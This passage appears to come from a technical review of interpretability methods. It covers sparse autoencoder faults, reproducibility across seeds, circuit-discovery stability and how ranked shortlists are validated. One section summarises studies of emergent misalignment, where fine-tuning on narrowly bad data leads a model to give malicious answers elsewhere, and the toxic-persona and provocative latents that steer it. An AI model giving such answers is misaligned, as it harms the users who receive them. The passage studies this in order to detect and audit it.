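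The cause is the reconstruction loss. In the second case, 20% of inputs contain A alone and 5% contain both features. Suppose the latent reads and writes along one direction of length 1, without biases. If that direction is exactly A, the latent misses B and the average squared error is 0.05. Tilting the direction towards B by a small amount t lowers the error by about 0.1t on inputs with both features and raises it by about 0.2t² on inputs with A alone. For small t, the decrease is larger than the increase, so some tilt helps. At the best tilt, the direction contains 0.24 times as much B as A, which agrees with the experiment, and the error is 0.038. A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because B occurs only with A and the tilt doesn't make the latent fire more often.

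This minimum doesn't depend on the random seed, so every training run should produce the same mixture. A latent can therefore appear in every dictionary and still be wrong.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens and made two copies of each. They added 64 latents to one copy and trained both on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's output direction should lose that part. They defined the hedging degree as how far the old latents' directions differ between the two copies within the space spanned by the new latents, minus the same figure for 64 random directions.

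The hedging experiments tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2b, with Llama-3.2-1b as a second model to check the results. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, hedging was far worse in narrow SAEs, especially below about 4,096 latents, but it was above zero at every width. Random directions are a lenient control because two copies of an SAE probably drift apart more along directions that real activations use, so some of the small remaining effect in wide SAEs may not be hedging.

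### Absorption, splitting and the effect on scores

Absorption happens when one feature implies another. For example, a latent for US cities might not fire on "New York" because a separate New York latent fires instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this because the New York latent can write both "US city" and "New York" into the reconstruction, so one latent is active instead of two. Wider SAEs have more room for specific latents, so absorption increases with width, while hedging decreases.

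Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activations alone, then the first few hundred, and so on. But the smallest groups act as very narrow SAEs, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues reduced the weight on the smaller groups, which improved several benchmark scores. They also show that one weight can't always cancel both absorption and hedging.

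Splitting is simpler: a larger SAE replaces one general latent with several specific ones.

Each fault affects scores differently. The hedged latent from the toy model has a direction that is 0.97 along A and 0.23 along B. Suppose the output depends only on B and rises by 1 when B is present. On an input with A alone, ablating the latent lowers the output by 0.22, because the ablation subtracts some B that was never there. On an input with both features, ablation lowers the output by only 0.28, although B's true effect is 1. A researcher who looked at the latent's activating examples would find A in all of them and would probably attribute the effect to A instead of B.

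As an example of absorption, suppose the output rises by 1 whenever a prompt mentions a US city, and New York is the city in 20% of such prompts. On average, the US-city latent scores 0.8 and the New York latent scores 0.2. On the New York prompts alone, they score 0 and 1, so someone who made a shortlist from those prompts would wrongly conclude that the behaviour is specific to New York.

If ten latents split a concept, each might score 1 on a different tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest. Each then averages 0.1, so an unrelated latent that scores 0.2 on every prompt ranks above all ten. Their scores are low because they are averaged over prompts, not because interchangeable copies share the credit. Ranking latents separately for each prompt would find them, but grouping latents by co-activation would not, because the ten are never active together.

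*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured how often latents miss inputs they should respond to, because of absorption or for other reasons. The study used a language model to write new texts resembling those that activate a latent, then counted how many did activate it. In an SAE with about a million latents, 82 of 1,347 highly interpretable latents responded to at most half of the new texts. Poor texts did not explain the failures, since human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider. A latent that misses half of the relevant prompts will have roughly half the average attribution score it should have, and its activating examples do not reveal this.

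### The same data with a different seed

To compare two SAEs, researchers first have to match their latents, because the numbering is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They matched once by encoder direction, which determines when a latent fires, and once by decoder direction, which the latent adds to the SAE's output when it fires. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

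By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. Many unmatched latents were still easy to interpret, so a clear explanation doesn't mean a latent will recur in another SAE.

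Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that much higher consistency is possible, and report an average cosine of 0.80 between matched decoder directions on the same model. This average is not the share of latents that recur. If 80% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.20, the average would also be 0.80. Their dictionaries were also half the size, and they chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so their result doesn't contradict the 42%. In their results, the average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common.

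The two papers disagree about which kind of SAE is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with L1 SAEs, which penalise the sum of the activations, whereas Song and colleagues found more with TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active latents on each token. The L1 SAEs in the second study had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average overlap and may explain part of the difference.

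Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent had a counterpart in the other runs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% recurred in at most 5%. L1 SAEs with a similar number of active latents were more stable, with corresponding figures of 81% and 0.3%, but they explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs. Training TopK SAEs on 10 billion tokens still left about 8% of the latents unstable.

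The unstable latents were less important on average. They fired less than half as often as stable ones, and masking four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did less damage to the model's predictions. This suggests that instability is less of a problem for a shortlist based on ordinary text, but a rare behaviour might still depend on a rarely active latent.

When latents differ between training runs, the SAEs may often be describing the same region of activation space in different ways. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues used 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also described the unstable latents from other runs well.

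This doesn't guarantee that shortlists will agree. The unstable latents spanned a space whose effective dimension was about 60% of the full space's, and even a random subspace of that size contains 60% of a vector's squared length on average.

Good reconstruction isn't evidence of reproducible latents either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the full SAE, but only 29% of the latents in one TopK-type SAE met Paulo and Belrose's definition of shared.

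Several groups have tried to make dictionaries more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, kept those that recurred most often and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It had many fewer unstable latents than an ordinary SAE and explained almost as much variance, but it required training several SAEs first. They also describe earlier work by Fel and colleagues, who tie each direction to examples in the data. Li (2026) reports in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* that Brzozowski and Chung later traced the stability of that method to its initialisation and to how researchers measured it.

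### Finding the active latents is a sparse regression

Even with a fixed dictionary, finding which latents are active in an activation vector x is a sparse regression. The coordinates of x take the place of prompts, the directions dᵢ are the predictors, and the activations fᵢ are the coefficients. The lasso's selection condition therefore applies, and it can fail if an inactive latent's direction overlaps with the directions of several active latents.

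The classical guarantee uses the dictionary's coherence μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. If k latents are active and one regresses an inactive direction on the active ones, the absolute weights add up to at most

kμ / (1 − (k − 1)μ)

The selection condition holds if this is below 1, which rearranges to

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

With a maximum overlap of 0.1, the right-hand side is 5.5, so the bound guarantees recovery for at most 5 active latents.

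Trained SAEs are far outside this range. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and any 16,384 directions in that space include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.035. For any dictionary of that size, the bound therefore covers at most 14 active latents, but the main SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' work used 64. A single pair of directions with a cosine of 0.5 reduces the guarantee to one active latent.

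The bound has to cover the worst possible combination of latents, and most combinations overlap much less, so it doesn't show that trained SAEs choose the wrong latents. For random directions, Wainwright's formula with 768 samples and 16,384 candidates gives a limit of about 37 active latents. This limit is only a rough guide for a trained dictionary, where related latents have similar directions and tend to be active together.

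An SAE's encoder applies one matrix multiplication and a cut-off instead of solving the regression, so it may miss latents that the lasso would find. But its weights are fitted to the combinations that occur in practice, so it may work well on typical inputs even though it has no worst-case guarantee.

Song and colleagues use a related theorem to argue that training can find a unique dictionary. The theorem applies to dictionaries in which no two different combinations of k latents produce the same vector. If two such dictionaries reproduce a suitable set of examples exactly, using k active latents for each example, their directions must be the same apart from order and scale.

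The theorem uses 940,800 examples for a dictionary with 16 latents, 3 of them active at a time. In a synthetic test with a dictionary of that size, TopK SAEs trained on only 50,000 examples learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true ones. The theorem doesn't apply directly to SAEs on language models, because those SAEs don't reproduce activations exactly.

Another of their tests shows that a dictionary can be accurate without being reproducible. When the SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features, the average cosine similarity with the true features was 0.95, but between runs it was only 0.77. Because there were spare latents, different runs could learn different good matches for the same feature.

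### Comparing shortlists across dictionaries

Someone who wants to know whether a shortlist would survive a change of dictionary shouldn't compare latent numbers. Even matching latents one to one can be misleading. Suppose one shortlist contains three perpendicular directions, e₁, e₂ and e₃, and another contains

- b₁ = (2e₁ + 2e₂ − e₃)/3
- b₂ = (2e₁ − e₂ + 2e₃)/3
- b₃ = (−e₁ + 2e₂ + 2e₃)/3

No vector in one list has a cosine above 0.67 with any vector in the other, so a threshold of 0.7 gives no matches and a Jaccard index of 0. But both lists span the same three-dimensional space, so removing that whole space from the activations would have the same effect whichever list is used.

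A better comparison is the average share of each direction's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the other list. This average is 1 in this example but would be about 0.013 for two random lists of ten directions in 768 dimensions, so a high value for short lists is unlikely to be due to chance.

But two sets of latents can span the same space and still differ in which vectors they can reproduce. In the example, e₁ equals (2b₁ + 2b₂ − b₃)/3, which requires a negative activation for b₃. SAE latents normally can't have negative activations, so the second dictionary can't reproduce e₁ exactly with these three latents.

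Li tested behaviour directly, though only in vision models. Li ablated a latent in one SAE, then its match in another, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair counted as equivalent if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. Among pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, between 59% and 89% passed.

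Small differences in direction and activation can add up. If two latents have equal overall strength, a decoder cosine of 0.9, and a cosine of 0.9 between their activations across inputs, the squared difference between their contributions to the layer is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.38 times the squared size of either contribution.

Li also tried to reproduce each ablation with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. This succeeded for at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of weak matches in each setting. Two SAEs can therefore cover similar directions but divide the inputs between latents in incompatible ways.

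For two shortlists, the corresponding test is to ablate all the latents on one list at once, do the same separately for the other, and compare the changes in output prompt by prompt. Both changes need to be large enough to compare. For instance, if each list contains only one member of a redundant pair, both ablations may leave the output unchanged, and the lists would appear to agree.

Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. These SAEs are therefore not fully independent, and agreement between them may overstate how stable a shortlist would be if they were retrained from a new seed.

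## How reproducible rankings are in language models

Shortlists of heads or edges avoid the dictionary problem because these components belong to the model itself. Méloux and colleagues tested how reproducible shortlists of edges are in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Each shortlist was a circuit built from the highest-scoring edges. The tasks were the indirect-object task, subject-verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb to fit the noun) and greater-than, in which a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32.

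### How much one edge's score varies

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on every prompt of the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. The coefficient of variation of an edge's effect across prompts (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was often about 0.5 for exact effects and above 1 for estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP). The EAP estimates generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but their means were smaller by a larger factor.

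These figures describe scores on single prompts. A ranking uses averages, which vary much less. Suppose two edges have true average effects that differ by 5%, and their scores vary independently across prompts. The averages then put them in the wrong order this often:

| Number of prompts | Coefficient of variation 0.5 | Coefficient of variation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 13% |
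| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Doubling the coefficient of variation quadruples the number of prompts needed for the same error rate. Even with four times as many prompts, EAP takes far less compute than exact scoring, which needs about 65,000 runs per prompt for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. Variation between prompts is therefore a problem mainly for small datasets and for edges with nearly equal scores.

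### New samples and new wording

Méloux and colleagues next looked at whole circuits, which they found with EAP-IG (the version of EAP that averages gradients along a path). They repeated the search on 100 bootstrap datasets, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was:

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
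|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
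| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Only one of the eight bootstrap results reaches the tentative threshold of 0.8, and it comes from a circuit with a single edge. Without that result, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50. The paraphrase average excludes subject-verb agreement. For the five combinations with both bootstrap and paraphrase results, the bootstrap average is 0.43.

The index is very sensitive to single-edge changes when circuits are small. With the default settings, the indirect-object circuits in both Llama models had seven edges, so swapping one edge lowers the index to 0.75. Any circuit with fewer than nine edges drops below 0.8 after a single swap. The bootstrap averages of 0.39 and 0.34 still indicate more than one swap, since two seven-edge circuits with an index near 0.39 share only about four edges.

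The higher index for paraphrases is weak evidence for Méloux and colleagues' suggestion that the mechanism may be more robust to rewording than to resampling. Two bootstrap samples should differ from each other about as much as two new samples of the same size, so the large gap between the first two columns suggests that something else changed too, perhaps the number of prompts or the size of the circuits. The circuit error (the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers) also suggests this. For Llama on the indirect-object task, it was 0.66 with bootstrap samples but 0.15 with new datasets and 0.16 with paraphrases.

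### Changing the scoring method

Méloux and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and compared seven scoring set-ups on Llama-Instruct. For the greater-than task, the reference was a 28-edge circuit found by EAP-IG with average activations as replacements. Using activations from corrupted prompts instead, and combining scores by their median rather than their sum, produced a circuit whose Jaccard index with the reference was 0.086.

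The new circuit had 10 edges, three of which were among the original 28. Even if all 10 had been in the original, the index would have been only 0.36, because the lists differ so much in length. Changing only the replacement activations gave a 16-edge circuit with an index of 0.571, which is 16/28, so the original circuit contained all 16 edges. A low index can therefore mean that two methods disagree about which edges matter, or just that one method keeps more of them.

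Length doesn't explain every disagreement. On the indirect-object task, a variant that uses gradients from only the clean and corrupted prompts produced a nine-edge circuit that shared only one edge with the six-edge reference circuit. However, all seven circuits in that comparison reproduced the model's answers poorly, with errors between 0.69 and 0.82. Their instability shows that this procedure is unreliable on this task, but the model may still have a stable mechanism.

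Varying many settings at once produced 330 circuits for GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit. About half of these appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, 94 in at least 30%, and seven in over 80%. Nearly all edges were therefore left out whatever the settings, and a handful were usually included, but whether most of the few hundred others were included depended on the settings. A Jaccard index counts all edges equally, so it can hide the fact that a few edges appear in most circuits.

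### Prompts with different templates

Wu and colleagues studied resampling and rewording separately. To test resampling, they kept the sentence template and the number of edges fixed, drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, and compared the resulting circuits. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Conductance-based scoring sometimes gave more stable circuits than EAP-IG. Both methods used the same prompts and target sizes, so the difference must come from the scoring method.

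To test whether rewording a prompt changes the circuit, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups by template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can express the task in an unlimited number of templates.

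Circuits for different templates differed less in a set of small models trained on code. When circuits contained about 5.2% of all edges, the average Jaccard index between templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.45. Two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03, while two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.37 share 54% of their edges. Some of these models were trained to have mostly zero weights, which makes circuits smaller, but Wu and colleagues found no strong evidence that this forced the models to use one circuit for all templates.

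These results are compatible with the average of 0.799 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, which gave the clearest split. A paraphrase may also change a sentence less than a new template does. Finally, Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a dataset before selecting edges, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts.

Averaging scores over prompts can hide that different prompts rely on different edges. Suppose half the prompts use template A and half use template B, and each template relies on its own ten edges, all with equal scores. The two templates' circuits share no edges, but averaging over all the prompts gives the 20 edges similar scores, and a top-20 list is the same in every repetition. A top-10 list contains only the edges of whichever template has more prompts in the sample, so two repetitions either agree completely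 or not at all.

### Different circuits that do the same work

Low overlap between circuits would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable. Makou and colleagues tested whether they were, using a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture of all four as a control.

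The study extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total, using new words and prompts each time. It used ACDC, which prunes edges whose removal barely changes the output, because EAP-IG performed poorly on this task. In models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

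Two circuits from the same word-frequency band had an average Jaccard index of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. For circuits from different bands, the average was only 0.013 to 0.032 lower. Someone who extracted one circuit for rare words and one for common words could easily have concluded that the model processes them differently, even though two circuits for the same band would have differed almost as much.

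To find out what the differing edges do, Makou and colleagues counted how many of the five conditions each edge appeared in. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, 15% of the edges appeared in all five, and this universal core recovered only 13.7% of the circuits' accuracy. Adding the edges found in just one band raised accuracy by about 0.76 on that band. The gain on the other conditions was 97% as large, whereas edges specialised for one band should have helped much less elsewhere. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy very little.

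The universal core plus edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit accuracy in all models above 70 million parameters. Evidently, more than one set of edges can complete the core. Keeping only the edges selected in at least two of the three repetitions raised accuracy by about five percentage points, which supports the idea behind stability selection.

To check that the method can detect real specialisation, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. Ablation confirmed that the rules used different components in six of these models, and the circuit analysis detected the difference. A smaller repetition on subject-verb agreement again gave circuits that differed in structure but worked across frequency bands.

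The circuits ACDC finds aren't fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. The conclusion also depends on the test keeping only the selected edges. Keeping every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, as many studies do, can overstate accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and make incomplete circuits look interchangeable.

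This study only partly answers Wu and colleagues, because it varied the words but not the sentence structure. They give one example of a circuit that failed to transfer between templates. They found one circuit on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and another on "The teachers the parent", and the two had a Jaccard index of 0.13. Their metric was the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the wrong ones. For the second prompt, it was 0.120 in the full model, 0.072 with the prompt's own circuit and −0.224 with the first prompt's circuit.

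They interpret the negative value as the borrowed circuit pushing the model the wrong way. But in this test, every edge outside the circuit keeps its activation from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the opposite verb form. Even an empty circuit would probably give a negative value, so the result may only mean that the borrowed circuit failed to help. Transfer in the other direction worked fairly well, scoring 0.257 compared with 0.353 for the full model. One pair of prompts can't settle whether template-specific circuits are interchangeable. That would require running Makou and colleagues' transfer tests across templates.

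### Stable rankings and generalisation

Sometimes a ranking changes between prompts because the model handles them differently. Sun uses such changes to study generalisation. He compares rankings by Spearman's correlation across all edges, to avoid choosing a cut-off.

He applied this to addition in Gemma 2 2B. Each of the two numbers had one to eight digits, which gave 64 types of problem, and he ranked the edges separately for each type. When he connected types whose rankings correlated at 0.6 or more, they formed roughly five groups. Problems with a longer first number mostly fell into a different group from problems with a longer second number.

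A model that had learned that a + b equals b + a could treat both orders alike. Gemma's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two orders, so the split in the rankings matched a real weakness, although some other property of the problems could affect both accuracy and edge scores. The threshold of 0.6 is also hard to interpret without knowing how well rankings from different samples of the same type of problem agree. Still, the example shows why a low correlation between rankings isn't always a fault in the method.

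### Circuits with guarantees

Even when a method finds the same circuit on every sample, that circuit may fail on inputs slightly different from the ones tested. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) addresses this with a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. The algorithm tries removing components one at a time and accepts a removal only if the verifier proves that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full model's output for every input in the range.

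They tested it on four small image models. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by an ordinary search, which checks sampled inputs, stayed within the tolerance over the whole range. All the certified circuits did, by construction, and they were only slightly larger. On the CIFAR-10 image set, for example, they averaged 19 filters instead of 16. But finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second, and current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

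Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against changes in the replacement activations. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test in 33% to 63% of cases. Certification makes the result less dependent on an arbitrary baseline, at least within the certified range.

A circuit that is guaranteed to work may not be the only one that does. In the running example, y = min(1, a + b) + 0.4c, the circuits {a, c} and {b, c} both reproduce the full output of 1.4, and no smaller circuit does, so a search could certify either one.

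Hadad and colleagues' blocking sets are more useful for finding alternatives. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal leaves no working circuit. The smallest blocking sets in the running example are {c} and {a, b}. Together they include every relevant component and show that a and b can replace each other, which neither circuit shows. The search has to test groups of components, so the computation required grows quickly with group size, and the experiments stopped at groups of three.

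### Which causes more data would remove

A larger dataset reduces the sampling error in average scores and the random part of an estimator's error, but not the estimator's bias. If EAP underestimates a saturated edge on every prompt, more prompts make the edge's low rank more reproducible without making it correct. Two estimators with different biases can disagree however large the dataset is. Comparing estimated and exact scores on the same prompts separates bias from sampling error.

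When a dataset mixes templates that the model processes with different mechanisms, adding prompts makes the average for that mixture more precise, but another researcher with a different mixture can still get a different ranking. Scoring each template separately shows whether the rankings differ, and Wu and colleagues recommend finding circuits this way. If the templates share a ranking, the researcher can safely combine them.

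Adding prompts slowly reduces the number of edges that could fall on either side of the cut-off. If scores are spread evenly around the cut-off, the number of these edges is proportional to the standard error, so halving their number takes four times as many prompts. Adding prompts does not remove exact ties. Changing the cut-off can add or remove many edges without changing their order, as with the 16-edge circuit contained in the 28-edge one.

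How much redundancy affects reproducibility depends on how the method selects edges. EAP-IG scores each edge in the intact model, so two interchangeable edges get equal scores, and their order matters only if the cut-off falls between them. Greedy pruning keeps only one, so a small difference in the data can determine which, and can also alter later decisions. More prompts would make the choice consistent if one edge had a slightly larger effect, but the resulting circuit would still leave out a valid alternative.

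These experiments give much stronger evidence of instability than of correlated components as its cause. Méloux and colleagues say that their results are consistent with several circuits being equally valid but don't prove it, because sampling noise and estimator error could also be responsible. The template experiments suggest a mixture of mechanisms. Makou and colleagues come closest to showing redundancy, since different sets of edges improved performance in the same way. But interchangeable edges need not have correlated activations, and the transfer test doesn't measure whether they do.

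To test the effect of correlation, a researcher could compare pairs of components whose average scores are equally close but whose co-activation differs. If strongly co-active pairs swapped ranks more often when the prompts were resampled, correlation would be contributing to the instability. To test for redundancy, the researcher could look for pairs in which one component tends to be selected when the other is not, then check them by ablating both components together.

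## Does a shortlist point to the right components?

Nobody knows in advance which components of a large language model are the right ones, so researchers usually check a shortlist by changing the listed components and observing what the model does. Two OpenAI studies did this with SAE latents to investigate emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, also makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Both studies tested only the top of a ranking, because each dictionary had about 2 million latents.

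### Ranking by activation difference

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 44 prompts, encoded the activations with the same SAE, and ordered the latents by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered the original model by pushing its activations along the direction of each of 1,000 candidate latents in turn. They selected the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

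The final ten latents ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by activation increase, so a top-100 list would have included only four of them. The ranking is still informative, because those four were the strongest and a random ordering of the 1,000 candidates would put just one of the ten in the top 100 on average. But the strongest, which the paper calls the "toxic persona" latent, ranked behind nine that didn't make the final ten. The true share recovered could also be lower than 40%, because the study didn't steer any latents outside the 1,000.

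The ten directions are more similar to one another than random latents are, and several relate to sarcasm. Steering with one therefore partly steers with the others, so the results are not independent.

An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding can't choose prompts that bring out the problem. *Persona Features* partly tested this situation by also ranking latents using only the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents remained in the top 100. But the steering step still needed a grader who knew which behaviour to look for, and the paper describes its case as a relatively straightforward audit because the misbehaviour was already known and easy to reproduce.

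### Ranking by attribution difference

A latent can become more active after fine-tuning without affecting the answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore ranked latents by attribution, which needs only the misaligned model. In their first case study, a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information gave both acceptable and malicious answers to some prompts. They collected 35 pairs, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer to the same prompt, and computed every latent's gradient-based attribution score for both answers. They ranked the latents by the score for the misaligned answer minus the score for the aligned one, averaged over the prompt's tokens and over the pairs.

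Because both answers follow the same prompt, the activations on its tokens are identical, and only the gradients differ. At each token, the difference is

(excess of the activation's projection over its average) × (effect on the misaligned answer − effect on the aligned answer)

where "effect" means how fast the answer's log-probability rises along the latent's direction. If the projection is 2 above average and the two effects are 0.3 and 0.1, the difference is 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4. A latent that becomes active only while the model is writing its answer gets little or no credit, since the average covers only the prompt.

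In one case study, researchers steered with each of the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences, downwards in the misaligned model and upwards in a separate aligned model. GPT-5 graded the answers. They did the same with the top 100 latents by activation difference. The attribution list contained more latents that changed the rate of misalignment, and their average effect was larger. A second case study, using 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately, gave the same result. This is good evidence that attribution was the better screening method in these two cases, because the steering test doesn't rely on the gradient approximation used in attribution.

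One latent ranked first in both case studies and had the largest upward steering effect of any latent on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It activates most strongly on emotionally charged political writing, and steering with it produces aggressive, extreme language, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent.

That agreement doesn't show whether the rest of the list is stable. The post reports no reranking on resampled pairs, no results from a second dictionary, and no joint steering or ablation of similar latents. With 35 pairs, the order could easily be noisy. If two latents have average scores that differ by 20%, and each latent's score varies between pairs with a standard deviation of twice its average, they would be ranked in the wrong order about 34% of the time with 35 pairs and 19% with 148. Because the score uses projections,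 several similar latents could also be on the list because of just one active latent.

### What steering establishes

Steering shows that pushing the model along a latent's direction can produce or suppress a behaviour. It doesn't show that the latent produced the behaviour in the first place. To see why, add a fourth component to the running example:

y = min(1, a + b + d) + 0.4c

On the input being explained, a, b and c are 1 as before, but d is 0, so d contributes nothing to the output. From a baseline where everything is 0, raising d to 1 increases the output by 1, as raising a or b would. A steering test would therefore count d as a cause of the behaviour even though d played no part in it.

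Steering downwards doesn't solve this, because it subtracts a chosen amount, while ablation removes only what the component contributed. On the original input, subtracting 2 from d makes the first term min(1, 1 + 1 − 2) = 0, so the output falls by 1 even though d was inactive. Subtracting 2 from a also lowers the output by 1, because a becomes negative and cancels b, although ablating a alone changes nothing.

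Attribution partly compensates for this, because an inactive latent normally gets a low score. A high score and a successful steering result are two different kinds of evidence that a latent matters. The missing test is to ablate the latent at its natural strength, together with any similar latents. Steering the listed latents also provides no evidence about the millions that nobody tested.

Steering strength also affects the comparison. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) steers open-weight models in both directions, using the strength that produces the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. The reported effect is therefore the best of several attempts, and random latents need the same search before their effects are comparable. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do show the typical range for random latents beside their results, which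 rules out that any sufficiently strong steering would have the same effect.

A convincing label is much weaker evidence. Many of the top attribution latents were associated with suggestive words, such as "fraudulent", "hacker" and "satan". *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 90 SAEs and found only a weak relation between how well a language model could explain their latents and how well those latents steered. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.298, which means the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. When the researchers kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, the correlation fell to about zero.

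### Models with planted circuits

Researchers can check a ranking against a mechanism they built themselves. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes how this works in InterpBench, a collection of small transformers. Researchers first write a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into transformer weights. The researchers then train a new transformer to carry out the same computation with the same circuit, but with weights more like those of an ordinary trained model.

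Retraining matters because compiled models can be too easy a test. In *InterpBench* (2024), in all but five cases, the pruning method ACDC separated true edges from false ones at least as well on the compiled models as on the retrained ones. But even a retrained model has one intended mechanism, while an ordinary language model may also have backups.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, tested three methods on 16 InterpBench models and a planted version of the indirect-object task. The recovered circuits differed from the true ones by an average of 3.61 edges for EAP, 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.16 for their own method, CircuitLasso. Between 72% and 81% of these errors were missing edges. EAP-IG, for example, missed an average of 1.65 true edges per model and added 0.54 false ones. A looser cut-off would have exchanged some missing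 edges for false ones. The counts don't translate directly into a share of true edges recovered, because the planted circuits differ in size.

CircuitLasso's result is surprising because the method fits a lasso to ordinary activations and never intervenes on the model. It predicts later components from earlier ones, so the order of computation determines the direction of each edge, but correlations between components could still produce false edges. On 11 of the 16 models it had exactly the same error as EAP-IG, which suggests that many of these cases are too simple to distinguish the methods. When Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to SAE latents in GPT-2 small, it linked a latent for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst. They consider this link spurious and attribute it to the two concepts often appearing in the same sentences.

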